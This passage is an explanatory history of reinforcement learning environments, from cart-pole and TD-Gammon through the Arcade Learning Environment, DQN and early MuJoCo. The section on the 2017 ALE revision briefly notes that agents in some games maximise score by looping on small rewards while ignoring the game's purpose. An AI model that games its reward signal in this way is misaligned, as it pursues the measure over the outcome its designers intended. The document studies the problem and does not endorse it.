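# Simulated environments and the deep reinforcement learning results that followed them

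## Reinforcement learning and its first simulators, 1983 to 2009

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Most other machine learning starts from examples gathered beforehand, such as labelled photographs or pages of text. A reinforcement learning program produces its own examples as it acts, so it needs an environment to act in. Some programs learn on physical machines, such as robots or model helicopters, but far more learn in simulations, because a simulated robot can fall without damage and a simulated game can run much faster than a real one.

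Deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with many-layered neural networks, became widely known in the 2010s through programs that played Atari games, StarCraft and Dota 2 or controlled simulated bodies. Each of those results depended on a simulated world that someone had already built or adapted, in several cases for another purpose. Whether a lack of simulated worlds had delayed the results depends on how long the worlds took to build, who built them, and what else was missing at the time. The earliest cases are small enough to examine in full, and they offer less evidence of such a delay than one might expect.

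### The learning loop in cart-pole

The usual teaching example is cart-pole. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged on top, and the pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, showed that a learning system with two simple neuron-like units could master the task. Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had already used the cart and pole for a learning program called BOXES. Charles Anderson later wrote a short C program, to accompany a 1988 report, that pairs the task with a larger network and shows every part of the learning loop.

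Four numbers describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *agent*, meaning the system that chooses actions, reads these four numbers as its *observation*. It then picks one of two *actions*, a push of 10 newtons to the left or to the right. The program works out what the push does. Write F for the push, θ for the pole's angle, ω for its angular velocity, m for the pole's mass (0.1), M for the combined mass of pole and cart (1.1), l for half the pole's length (0.5) and g for gravity (9.8). The physics is then

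c = (F + m l ω² sin θ) / M

angular acceleration = (g sin θ − c cos θ) / (l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M))

cart acceleration = c − m l (angular acceleration) cos θ / M

The last four lines of the simulation move everything forward by 0.02 seconds, adding each velocity times 0.02 to the matching position and each acceleration times 0.02 to the matching velocity.

After every push, the program returns a *reward*, a number whose total the agent learns to increase. In Anderson's version, the reward is 0 while the pole stays up and −1 when it leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A *step* is one action and the new observation and reward that follow it. A failure ends the *episode*, and the program puts the cart and pole back in a random starting position. The *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a small neural network that outputs the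 probability of pushing right.

Anderson included a sample run at the end of the file. In the first thousand episodes, the pole stayed up for an average of 13 steps, about a quarter of a second. Between episodes 3,001 and 4,000, the average was 28 steps. Episode 4,638 then lasted 180,000 steps, or one simulated hour, the limit at which the program stops. The first 4,000 failures took about 25 minutes of simulated time in total. This is a single run, so it proves little about how reliable the method was.

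### Two rules for learning from a step

Most of the later work descends from two learning rules, Q-learning and the policy gradient. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, which has led to a reward r and a new state s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

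Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) recommended the method as a direct route to optimal control. It has proven guarantees for problems where the next state depends only on the current state and action, even if the probabilities are unknown.

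A policy gradient method skips the table of estimates and adjusts the policy itself. If w stands for the weights of the policy network and π(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s, the update is

w ← w + α A ∇ log π(a | s)

where A measures how much better things turned out than expected, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights so as to make the chosen action more likely. A good surprise therefore makes the action more probable and a bad one makes it less so. Anderson's program has nearly this form. If p is the probability of pushing right, the program scales its correction by 1 − p after a push to the right and by −p after a push to the left, which is what the gradient of the logarithm gives for the network's output unit. For A it compares two successive predictions of how well things are going, from a second network that learns alongside the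 policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analysed this pairing of an "actor", the policy, with a "critic" that predicts.

Each formula needs only the state, the action, the reward and, directly or through a prediction, what came next. Neither includes anything specific to carts, poles or gravity, so an agent built on either one can in principle learn in any world that supplies this information. A new world can therefore make an old algorithm useful without changing it.

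### Why a recording cannot simply replace the world

Researchers in supervised learning, which works from labelled examples, can share their data as files. A reinforcement learning environment has to be a running program because, as Tanner and White (2009) point out in *RL-Glue*, it produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions and so cannot be stored as a data file.

In cart-pole, for example, one simulated second contains 50 pushes, each in one of two directions, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, about a million billion. A recording of one second contains only one of these sequences and doesn't directly show what would have happened if the agent had pushed the other way at the tenth step. As the policy changes, the agent also reaches situations that the old policy never reached. The early network in Anderson's run dropped the pole within a quarter of a second,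 so a log of its play has no example of a long, steady balance.

Recordings can still be useful, because Q-learning can learn from steps that another policy generated. Four numbers describe everything in cart-pole, so a large enough log of random play from random starting positions would cover most of what matters. But the maximum in the Q-learning formula picks the action with the highest estimate, even when that estimate is too high by mistake. In a live environment, the agent tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. A fixed recording may not include that action, especially if the environment is large, and the error then remains and spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

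### Four pieces of work

An *environment* is everything the agent acts on, and building one takes four pieces of work.

The *simulator* computes what happens next, and it need not have anything to do with learning. In cart-pole it is the physics described above. In other environments it may be a complete commercial game or a general program for the mechanics of jointed bodies.

The *interface* carries observations out of the simulator and actions into it. Anderson's is a few lines of code that rescale the four state variables for the network and convert the selected action into a force. The interface can be much harder to write when the simulator is a game made for a person with a screen and a joystick.

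A programmer also has to write the rules for *reward and episode end*, the code that detects success or failure, returns a number, and resets the world to a starting position. These rules are separate from the physics, so two programs can simulate the same world but set different learning tasks. The cart-pole program in the documentation of ROS, a software collection for robots, uses the same masses, force, time interval and failure limits as Anderson's. It gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is still up, while Anderson's gives no reward until failure and then −1.

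The last requirement is *speed and copying*. Learning takes thousands or millions of steps, so the simulator has to run faster than real time, without a person watching, and preferably in many copies at once. The total number of steps per second across all copies is the *throughput*. Cart-pole meets these requirements without modification, since each step is a few dozen arithmetic operations. A game that draws pictures and waits for a human player has to be modified before it is useful for training.

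One person can do all four for cart-pole in a page or two of code, which helps explain why the task has lasted. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents a current version, modelled on the 1983 paper and capped at 500 steps per episode.

### TD-Gammon

The most impressive learning result of the period, TD-Gammon, needed very little environment building. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote the program, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. In his 1995 paper, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, he gave ease of simulation as one of the attractions of board games, because a program can readily represent the board, the legal moves, the end of the game and the result. TD-Gammon ran on an RS/6000, an IBM workstation, according to Tech Monitor.

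Backgammon is a race between two players who move their checkers around a board according to dice. A player can hit a lone opposing checker, sending it back to the start, and can build walls of checkers to block the opponent. Tesauro estimated that there are more than 10²⁰ possible positions. Searching ahead had worked well in chess but was infeasible in backgammon on the machines of the day, because the dice and the choice of moves together give several hundred continuations for each turn. A program therefore had to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

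TD-Gammon's judge was a neural network that took a position and estimated the chances of each side winning a normal game or a double-value one. At each turn the program listed the legal moves, scored every resulting position with the network and took the best. The same network chose for both sides. This is *self-play*, training an agent on games against copies or earlier versions of itself, and it removed the need for an opponent. The program learned by the temporal-difference method, whose idea is that each prediction should agree with the one that follows it a move later:

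w(t+1) − w(t) = α [ Y(t+1) − Y(t) ] Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the earlier one was presumably too low, and the formula raises it. The sum applies the same correction to still earlier positions, multiplied by λ for each move further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), which is the only time the program receives information other than its own estimates.

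The network started with random weights, so it played its first games at random. These games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in ordinary play, which gave Tesauro reason to doubt that the network would learn anything. But in the first few thousand games it learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent and avoiding exposed checkers, and after tens of thousands it learned subtler ideas. The best network that was given only the positions of the checkers trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and had won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

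No other experiment of the time came as close to a direct comparison between learning from a dataset and learning from an environment. The result favours the environment more than the two programs' similar level of play suggests, because Neurogammon used hand-made features, extra inputs that encode expert concepts, and the self-taught network had none. When Tesauro gave the self-playing network those same features, it played much better than Neurogammon and every other backgammon program. The learning rule changed along with the source of the data, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the environment. Still, the expert games were fixed in number and contained the experts' mistakes, while self-play could continue for as long as the machine was free. According to the article *TD-Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki, version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games.

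Tesauro tested three versions against some of the best players in the world.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis, late 1991 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Leading players at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.025 |

For comparison, Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that the best earlier commercial program would lose 0.66 points a game against such opponents, and most commercial programs well over one. Self-play was only partly responsible for the later versions' improvement, since version 2.0 also used a short search ahead. In all versions, a separate formula that Tesauro added after training, and that involved no learning, handled the doubling of stakes.

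Forty games are too few to tell whether a program is slightly weaker or slightly stronger than Robertie, because the dice and the doubling of stakes can move the score by several points in one game. The wiki article also records a 100-game match in 1998, which TD-Gammon lost to the world champion by 8 points. Experts' detailed analysis of its moves was even more favorable, but part of that evidence is circular. The usual check was to have a computer play out a position thousands of times, and for the most striking examples that computer player was TD-Gammon. The change in human tournament play is harder to dismiss. For about 30 years, experts had answered certain opening rolls by moving a single checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher, a few leading players tried it with success, and by 1995 nearly everyone played it.

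The dates suggest that the environment for this result existed before the training methods did. Programs had played backgammon for years, and Hans Berliner's BKG had beaten the reigning world champion in a short match in 1979. The basic learning idea was older still, as Sutton (1988) traced temporal-difference learning back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The newer ingredients were a general form of that method, which Sutton published in 1988, a practical way of training networks with more than one layer, and a computer fast enough to play the games.

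Tesauro credited much of TD-Gammon's success to the dice in backgammon. They pushed the program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explored without a separate mechanism for exploration. Because of the dice and the rule that checkers normally move only forward, even random players eventually finished their games. In a game without chance, two random players might go round in circles forever, and the network would then never receive a reward. A fast, exact simulator was evidently not enough. Chess and Go were just as easy to simulate, and researchers were already trying the same method on them, but Go programs did not defeat the best professionals until 2016.

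Tesauro expected simulation to be the obstacle to applying reinforcement learning outside games. A trading program might have only a fixed amount of historical market data to learn from, and a robot has to cope with motors and physical motion. He advised starting with problems where a program could simulate most or all of the environment.

### RL-Glue and the competitions

In the years after TD-Gammon, most researchers tested new algorithms on a few small problems, such as cart-pole and mountain car. In mountain car, a car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build momentum; the usual citation is Sutton (1996), *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Such tasks were easy to program, so nearly everyone wrote their own versions, and journal articles had no room for every detail of the environment. Tanner and White complained that the resulting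 software was incompatible and that repeating someone else's experiment exactly was hard and sometimes impossible.

Their remedy, RL-Glue, was a standard interface that divides an experiment into four programs. The agent program contains the learning algorithm, and the environment program contains the task and returns observations and rewards. The experiment program starts the episodes and measures performance, and the RL-Glue program passes messages between agent and environment. The four can run as one program if they are all written in Java or all in C or C++. They can also run separately and communicate over a network connection, so an agent in Python can work with an environment in Java. Running them separately gives fewer steps per second, but the difference is negligible when the agent or simulator is itself slow.

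RL-Glue standardised the interface and the form in which an environment reports rewards, but it supplied no simulators and did not increase throughput. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) traced the software back to RL-Interface, a 1996 project by Richard Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria, which went through several designs and programming languages. For most of those thirteen years, the work seems to have competed with its developers' other duties. The web page of RLBench, a parallel effort to collect test problems, said the project was on hold because neither of its two organisers had found time for it in a year.

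Researchers had few shared test problems. RL-Glue's developers described the selection in their public library as "a bit limited", naming mountain car, Tetris and a few others. Piqle, a rival Java framework, offered 13 problems.

Competitions gave people a reason to add more environments. White's *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* announced an event with common evaluation software and a pentathlon for agents that could handle several tasks. The next round opened in November 2007 and ended at a workshop in Helsinki in July 2008. ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008) lists its six events: mountain car, Tetris, helicopter control, a real-time strategy game, a "polyathlon" of mixed tasks, and keepaway, in which simulated footballers try to hold on to the ball. Keepaway shows why an interface matters. The football simulator had offered the task for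 some time, but learning researchers could make little use of it without knowing how to program a football player.

Several of the organisers thought the standard way of testing was flawed. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) argued that researchers tuned their algorithms to a handful of environments and then reported the tuned scores. Their extreme example was mountain car, where the best policy was already known. A "learning algorithm" that carried out that policy from the first episode would beat every rival without learning anything. They proposed replacing the single task with a probability distribution over a family of tasks, such as mountain cars with different physics. Each test run then draws a new task, which the agent cannot know in advance. The 2008 competition used this method.

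They acknowledged that their remedy solves only part of the problem, because an algorithm can still fit one family of tasks too closely and fail on the next. Their complaint in 2009 was that the field lacked fair tests. Their model was the machine learning repository at the University of California, Irvine, whose shared data had let researchers in supervised learning compare methods directly. They did not claim that training in richer environments would make existing algorithms far more capable, and there was little reason to think so, given the small networks and hand-picked inputs then in use.

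By the end of the decade, the field still lacked a large set of varied tasks behind one interface, so nobody could easily check whether a single algorithm, with a single group of settings, would work on dozens of different problems. Few of the tasks came from outside the field. Researchers who design both the learner and the test can unintentionally make the test suit the learner, whereas a game written to entertain people has no such bias. Agents also received numbers that a person had chosen to describe the situation, such as an angle, a speed or the occupied squares of a board, while a human player would have had to work these out from a picture. TD-Gammon's gain from hand-made features indicates how much such choices could improve performance.

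Old video games offered all three, provided someone could connect a learning program to them. In 2009, Tanner and White listed projects that were connecting new environments to RL-Glue, including a mobile robot, a strategy game and an Atari emulator (a program that imitates the 1970s games console). The Arcade Learning Environment would soon make Atari games generally available to learning programs.

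## Atari games, from a volunteer-built emulator to the deep Q-network

Atari released its 2600 console in 1977 and shipped more than 25 million units. The machine had a 1.19-megahertz processor and 128 bytes of memory, and each game came on a cartridge that typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes of code. Hobbyists later wrote emulators that run the same code on an ordinary computer. One of these, Stella, dates from the mid-1990s, and its volunteer developers released the source code for anyone to use.

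Stella simulated dozens of varied games, none of them designed by learning researchers, and was available for free well over a decade before agents learned to play many of them. But it was built for a person watching a screen and using a joystick, and it had no way to send another program the score or signal that a game was over.

Yavar Naddaf, a master's student at the University of Alberta, built the missing tools on top of the Stella emulator. In *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games* (Naddaf, 2010), he wanted to create agents that could play many games without knowledge specific to any one of them. The console had over 900 titles, from Space Invaders to Video Chess, so a researcher could test one method on all of them. Naddaf named his tools the Atari 2600 Learning Environment, or ALE, and his colleagues later changed the name to the Arcade Learning Environment,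 keeping the initials.

### What the Alberta group added to Stella

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) described the finished system in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which appeared as a preprint that July and in a journal the following year. After each frame, the agent can receive either the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 possible colours, or the 1,024 bits of the console's memory. It then chooses one of 18 actions: the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed.

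The reward took more manual work because an Atari game shows its score only as coloured pixels. Naddaf had to find where each game keeps the score in the console's memory. The reward is usually the change in that number since the last frame. For Boxing, he subtracted the opponent's score from the player's. He usually detected the end of an episode from the number of lives, which in some games drops as late as 200 frames, or more than three seconds, after the fatal mistake. In the finished system, each game has a small class of code containing its scoring and ending rules, and supporting another game means writing a new class.

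ALE can also save the complete state of the console and restore it later. A program can try an action, see what happens and go back, so it can plan by searching possible futures. Searching all of them is infeasible, because with 18 actions and 60 frames a second, looking one second ahead would take about 10⁷⁵ simulated frames.

Naddaf separated the emulation from Stella's drawing and sound code so that the emulator could run on computing clusters. His version reached 2,000 frames a second, and the 2012 version reached 6,000, a hundred times the speed of the real console.

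Naddaf's acknowledgements mention two years at Alberta, and in that time he also wrote five game-playing agents and tested them on 54 games, so the first version of the interface took one student only part of two years. Two fellow students introduced him to the console's hardware and the emulation tools.

Other researchers could adopt ALE within weeks. Matthew Hausknecht, then a student at the University of Texas at Austin, kept a dated online notebook, *Atari Video Game Learning* (2010), whose early entries concern other problems. He switched to Atari games on 14 June 2011, citing Naddaf's thesis. By 13 July, a year before the preprint appeared, he had translated his Python code into C++ to fit ALE, and his planning program could simulate tens of thousands of steps per decision instead of hundreds.

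### The first scores

The Alberta group's learning agents used Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. Sarsa corrects an estimate using the action the agent actually takes in the next state, whereas Q-learning uses the best action there. The λ spreads each correction back over earlier steps, as in TD-Gammon. The agents used a linear function, a weighted sum of hand-designed features, rather than a neural network. The most successful set of features, BASS, removed the static background, divided the screen into a coarse grid and recorded which of eight colours appeared in each tile, as well as which pairs of these colour-tile combinations occurred together.

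Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of 123 suitable titles. The organisers of the 2008 competition had taken a similar precaution, on a smaller scale, against agents fitted to a single task. DISCO, a method designed to recognise objects on the screen, performed reasonably on the five tuning games but badly on the rest.

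The learning agents beat three simple baselines in only 40 of the 55 games. One baseline pressed buttons at random, another repeated a single action forever, and the third repeated an action 95 percent of the time and otherwise acted at random. In Tennis, the safest policy was never to serve, because no points could then be lost.

The same paper also reports results for UCT, a search method that used ALE's save and restore functions to explore promising sequences of actions before each move. UCT scored 290,700 in Asterix, where the best learner scored 987, and 5,132 in Seaquest, where the best learner scored 665. Between them, UCT and a simpler search method beat both the learners and the baselines in 49 of the 55 games. The comparison is unequal, since search had a perfect model of each game and took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Still, the results show that the environment allowed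 much better play, through the same interface and with the same rewards, than any learning method could achieve in 2012.

### How the deep Q-network learns

In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, presented a method that came much closer. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that took in the screen, which they called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Their expanded version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and extended the tests from seven games to 49.

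The 2015 version converts the screen to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the four most recent images, because a single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.

The stack goes into a *convolutional network*, a neural network whose first layers slide small filters across an image. A filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to a ball anywhere else, so the network does not have to learn to detect balls separately at each position. DQN has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units. The last layer outputs an estimate of Q(s, a) for each available action, so a single pass through the network rates every action.

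The agent acts at random with probability ε, which falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames and returns the change in score. During training, DQN counts every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so the same settings can work whether a game's points come in ones or thousands, but the agent cannot distinguish a small gain from a large one.

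Learning directly from each new step tends to go wrong, because successive screens are nearly identical and depend on what the agent is currently doing. An agent that favours moving left will mostly gather experience of the left side of the screen, and if it then starts favouring the right, its data will shift too. DQN addresses this with *experience replay*. It keeps the latest million steps in memory, each consisting of the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′. For each update it draws 32 of these steps at random, which mixes situations from many playthroughs and lets a single step contribute to many updates. Unlike a fixed recording, the memory keeps gaining new steps as the agent plays, so the agent can still correct its overestimates.

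For each sampled step, the program computes a target and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared error:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

error = ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )²

If the game ended at that step, the target is just r. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of a second network, the *target network*, an older copy of the first. The program refreshes the copy only after a fixed number of updates.

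The frozen copy prevents each update from immediately changing the targets. Suppose that a step gives no reward, and that the network values the current action at 9 and the best next action at 10. The target is then 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the update raises the 9. Because the two screens look almost the same, the update may also raise the 10 to, say, 10.5. Without the copy, the target is now about 10.4, and further updates can keep raising both estimates without any reward to justify it. With the copy, the target stays at 9.9 until the next refresh.

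The 2013 version had a smaller network and no separate target network, but it beat the earlier learning methods in all seven games. The last column below converts the reported scores to the 2015 paper's scale, where random play is 0 percent and the human player is 100 percent.

| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | DQN (2013) | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
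| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

In 2015, DQN beat the best earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In 29 games it reached at least 75 percent on the human scale, which was the paper's threshold for human-level play. The scale was based on a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so the comparison is with a competent newcomer rather than a record holder. The researchers trained a separate network for each game but kept the design and settings the same, and they had chosen the settings through informal trials on only five games. In Breakout, the agent learned to dig a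 tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where it destroyed many of them by itself.

Mnih and colleagues also switched off the new components one at a time, and performance fell each time. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* says that performance deteriorated severely without experience replay.

### Nine hours of emulation

The 2015 experiments ran for 50 million steps per game. The emulator advances four frames per step, so a full run covers 200 million frames, although the paper refers to the steps themselves as frames. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play. At 6,000 frames a second, the emulator takes about 9 hours.

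Learning took much longer than emulation. The 2013 paper reports that 50,000 updates of the network took roughly 30 minutes, or 36 milliseconds each. The published algorithm makes one update per step, and an emulator running at 6,000 frames a second produces the four frames of a step in less than 0.7 milliseconds. Emulation thus accounted for about 2 percent of the training time. At the real console's speed, four frames take 67 milliseconds, so training would have taken about three times as long. That would have been a serious inconvenience, but it would hardly have prevented the result.

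At the same rate, the 50 million steps of the later experiments would take roughly 500 hours, or three weeks, with one update per step, and about five days with one update every fourth step. The larger network of 2015 would increase these times, and faster hardware would reduce them. In either case, the nine hours of emulation are a small part of the total. Emulation speed limited training only for later learning methods that could use frames faster, some of which run Atari emulators on graphics processors.

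### What DQN had been waiting for

Most of DQN's components existed long before 2013. Kunihiko Fukushima published an ancestor of the convolutional network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had a well-known trained version by 1998. Q-learning dated from 1989. Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay by 1993 and combined it with Q-learning and a simple neural network, although his inputs were a few numbers rather than images. The target network was newer in form, but Martin Riedmiller, a co-author of both DQN papers, had published a method in 2005 that held its targets fixed while it retrained a network. Each pass through that method's steps took time proportional to all the data gathered so far, which made it too slow for large networks and millions of screens.

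On these dates alone, one could argue that the algorithm had been ready since the 1990s and lacked only the Atari environment. The first DQN paper came only three and a half years after Naddaf's thesis and 17 months after the ALE preprint. The researcher Alexander Wissner-Gross later computed a gap of two years between the interface and the result, which matches the journal papers of 2013 and 2015.

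DQN also depended on newer software and hardware. Its convolutions ran on code for graphics processors that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had published in 2012 with their image-recognition network. Even at 36 milliseconds per update, the experiments took days. On the processors of the 1990s they would have been infeasible, whatever games were available.

Earlier results had also discouraged researchers from combining reinforcement learning with neural networks. TD-Gammon's method had done less well in other board games, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. Theoretical work in the 1990s then showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit. Most of the field turned to linear methods, which had better convergence guarantees, and ALE's own baselines were linear. DQN had no such guarantee, but its developers reported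 that none of their experiments diverged.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that in 2016 a linear Sarsa agent with a new set of hand-designed features matched DQN in several games. In their own tests on the original five tuning games, that agent scored higher than DQN in two, lower in two and about the same in the fifth. A learning rule from the 1990s could therefore match DQN in some games, given the right features. Having the games to experiment on helped both approaches, but researchers found those features only after years of work on this particular set of games, while DQN's network learned its own.

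The *Nature* paper includes a rare record of how such work was divided. It credits four people with developing and testing the algorithms and nine with creating the testing platform, with one person in both groups. Two of the nine, Joel Veness and Marc Bellemare, had also co-authored ALE. The number of names doesn't measure hours or show what the platform work involved, but it suggests that running a learning system on 49 games took substantial engineering, even with a free emulator and a published interface.

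### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and neither did the early ALE. Every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without looking at the screen.

Several of ALE's developers wrote a program, the Brute, to show how far this could go. It stores a tree of every sequence it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally deviates from it to look for a better one. The Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games, according to Machado and colleagues, who cite *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015), an extended abstract on the platform.

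Their fix, which they call *sticky actions*, changes only the interface to the emulator. On each frame, with probability 0.25, the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action takes effect immediately 75 percent of the time, one frame late 19 percent of the time, and later still in the remaining 6 percent. The agent can choose a different action during the delay, which matters in games such as Q*bert, where one unwanted hop off the pyramid loses a life.

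The table gives average scores after 50 million frames, first in the original deterministic games and then with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

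The Brute's scores collapsed while DQN's barely changed, so in these five games, at least, DQN had learned to respond to the screen. As a precaution, its test games had also started with a random period of inaction, and 5 percent of the agent's choices had been random. The flaw in the environment had not produced the 2015 result, but it did make published scores hard to compare, because research groups had each invented their own way of adding randomness.

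The 2017 version of ALE also gave access to the games' alternative modes and difficulty levels, so researchers can test whether an agent copes with a variant of the game it trained on. In some games, an agent can still maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human player would regard as the point of the game. Neither change addresses this weakness in the reward.

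### Montezuma's Revenge

Agents did poorly at the platform game Montezuma's Revenge for most of the decade. It was among Naddaf's 50 test games in 2010, and every agent he tested on it averaged zero, including those that searched ahead. Bellemare and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the game seemed to need planning far beyond their methods. In 2015 it came last in the chart of DQN's results relative to human scores.

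Learning is difficult because points are rare. Until the agent scores for the first time, every reward in its memory is zero, so the Q-learning formula cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. The agent has to find the first points by accident. If that took 20 particular actions in a row, an agent choosing at random among 18 possible actions would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Random play in backgammon, by contrast, always ended with a winner.

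Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got around the problem by starting the agent at points that human players had reached. From some of these points, the next reward is close enough to find by chance. They reported a substantial improvement over earlier learning methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another game with few rewards. Their method keeps the game and its scoring but changes where episodes begin. Part of the gain therefore came from altering the environment, because human players had done the exploration that the agent could not.

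In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the human reference score in all 57 games of the set then in common use, including Montezuma's Revenge. By then, ALE had let learning programs play that game for ten years, with the same simulator and the same score as reward. Better hardware may have contributed, but the main change over those years was in how agents explored. For this game, the environment existed long before an algorithm that could play it well, which is the opposite of the claim that a lack of environments holds back results. But Montezuma's Revenge is only one game and a notoriously hard one, whereas the first deep network anyone tried on Breakout and Pong learned to play both well.

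### A saturated benchmark

Once most scores had passed the human level, researchers made the test harder by cutting the amount of practice, which required no change to the emulator. The usual run had been 200 million frames. A newer test, the 100k benchmark, allows 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, which is 500 times less experience than DQN had. That is less than two hours of play, and the emulator can run it in about a minute at 6,000 frames a second. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that agents have reached superhuman performance even on this benchmark.

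Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind writes that researchers increasingly regard ALE as saturated, because further gains are hard to obtain, and that this pushes them towards newer benchmarks. He thinks ALE is still useful for finding out why algorithms behave as they do. His main complaint is that people often treat "Atari" as one fixed task when it is a family of tasks that depends on software settings. For example, losing a life ends the episode by default in two popular libraries but not in two others, and this choice alone can greatly change DQN's score. So can the number of frames for which an action repeats, or the number of images stacked as input. When he compared DQN with its descendant Rainbow, which one ranked higher could depend on the games he included.

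People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle, a knob that turns smoothly, but ALE reduces its motion to a few discrete movements. A later version of ALE added continuous actions for the joystick, though not for the paddles. The console could not support tasks that need many continuous controls at once, such as moving the joints of a simulated body, so these required a different kind of simulator.

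## The MuJoCo physics engine and learned control of simulated bodies

To simulate a walking body, researchers use a *physics engine*, a program that computes how objects move, collide and push on one another. Cart-pole needs only two formulas for acceleration, but a humanoid has about two dozen joints that all affect each other, and its feet keep meeting and leaving the ground. In the 2010s, much of the deep reinforcement learning research on such bodies used MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa developed it at the University of Washington for planning movements without any learning.

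### Why the Washington group wrote an engine

Todorov writes in *MuJoCo*, his online book about the engine, that development began in 2009. His laboratory studied optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to carry out a movement, and existing simulators were inadequate for it.

The laboratory's main method was *model-predictive control*. The controller simulates about the next half second, adjusts a planned sequence of joint forces to improve the outcome, applies only the first of those forces, and then plans again from the body's new state. *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* (2012), by Tassa, Erez and Todorov, calculates how much simulation this takes. A body with 20 *degrees of freedom*, or independent ways to move, has 20 positions and 20 velocities. To find how each of these 40 values affects the plan, the controller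 nudges it up and down at each of 50 points, which takes 40 × 2 × 50 = 4,000 evaluations of the physics. Each evaluation covers 10 milliseconds, so together they simulate 40 seconds of motion (the paper gives 4, apparently a slip). The controller has about 10 milliseconds to do this, so the engine must run 4,000 times faster than real time.

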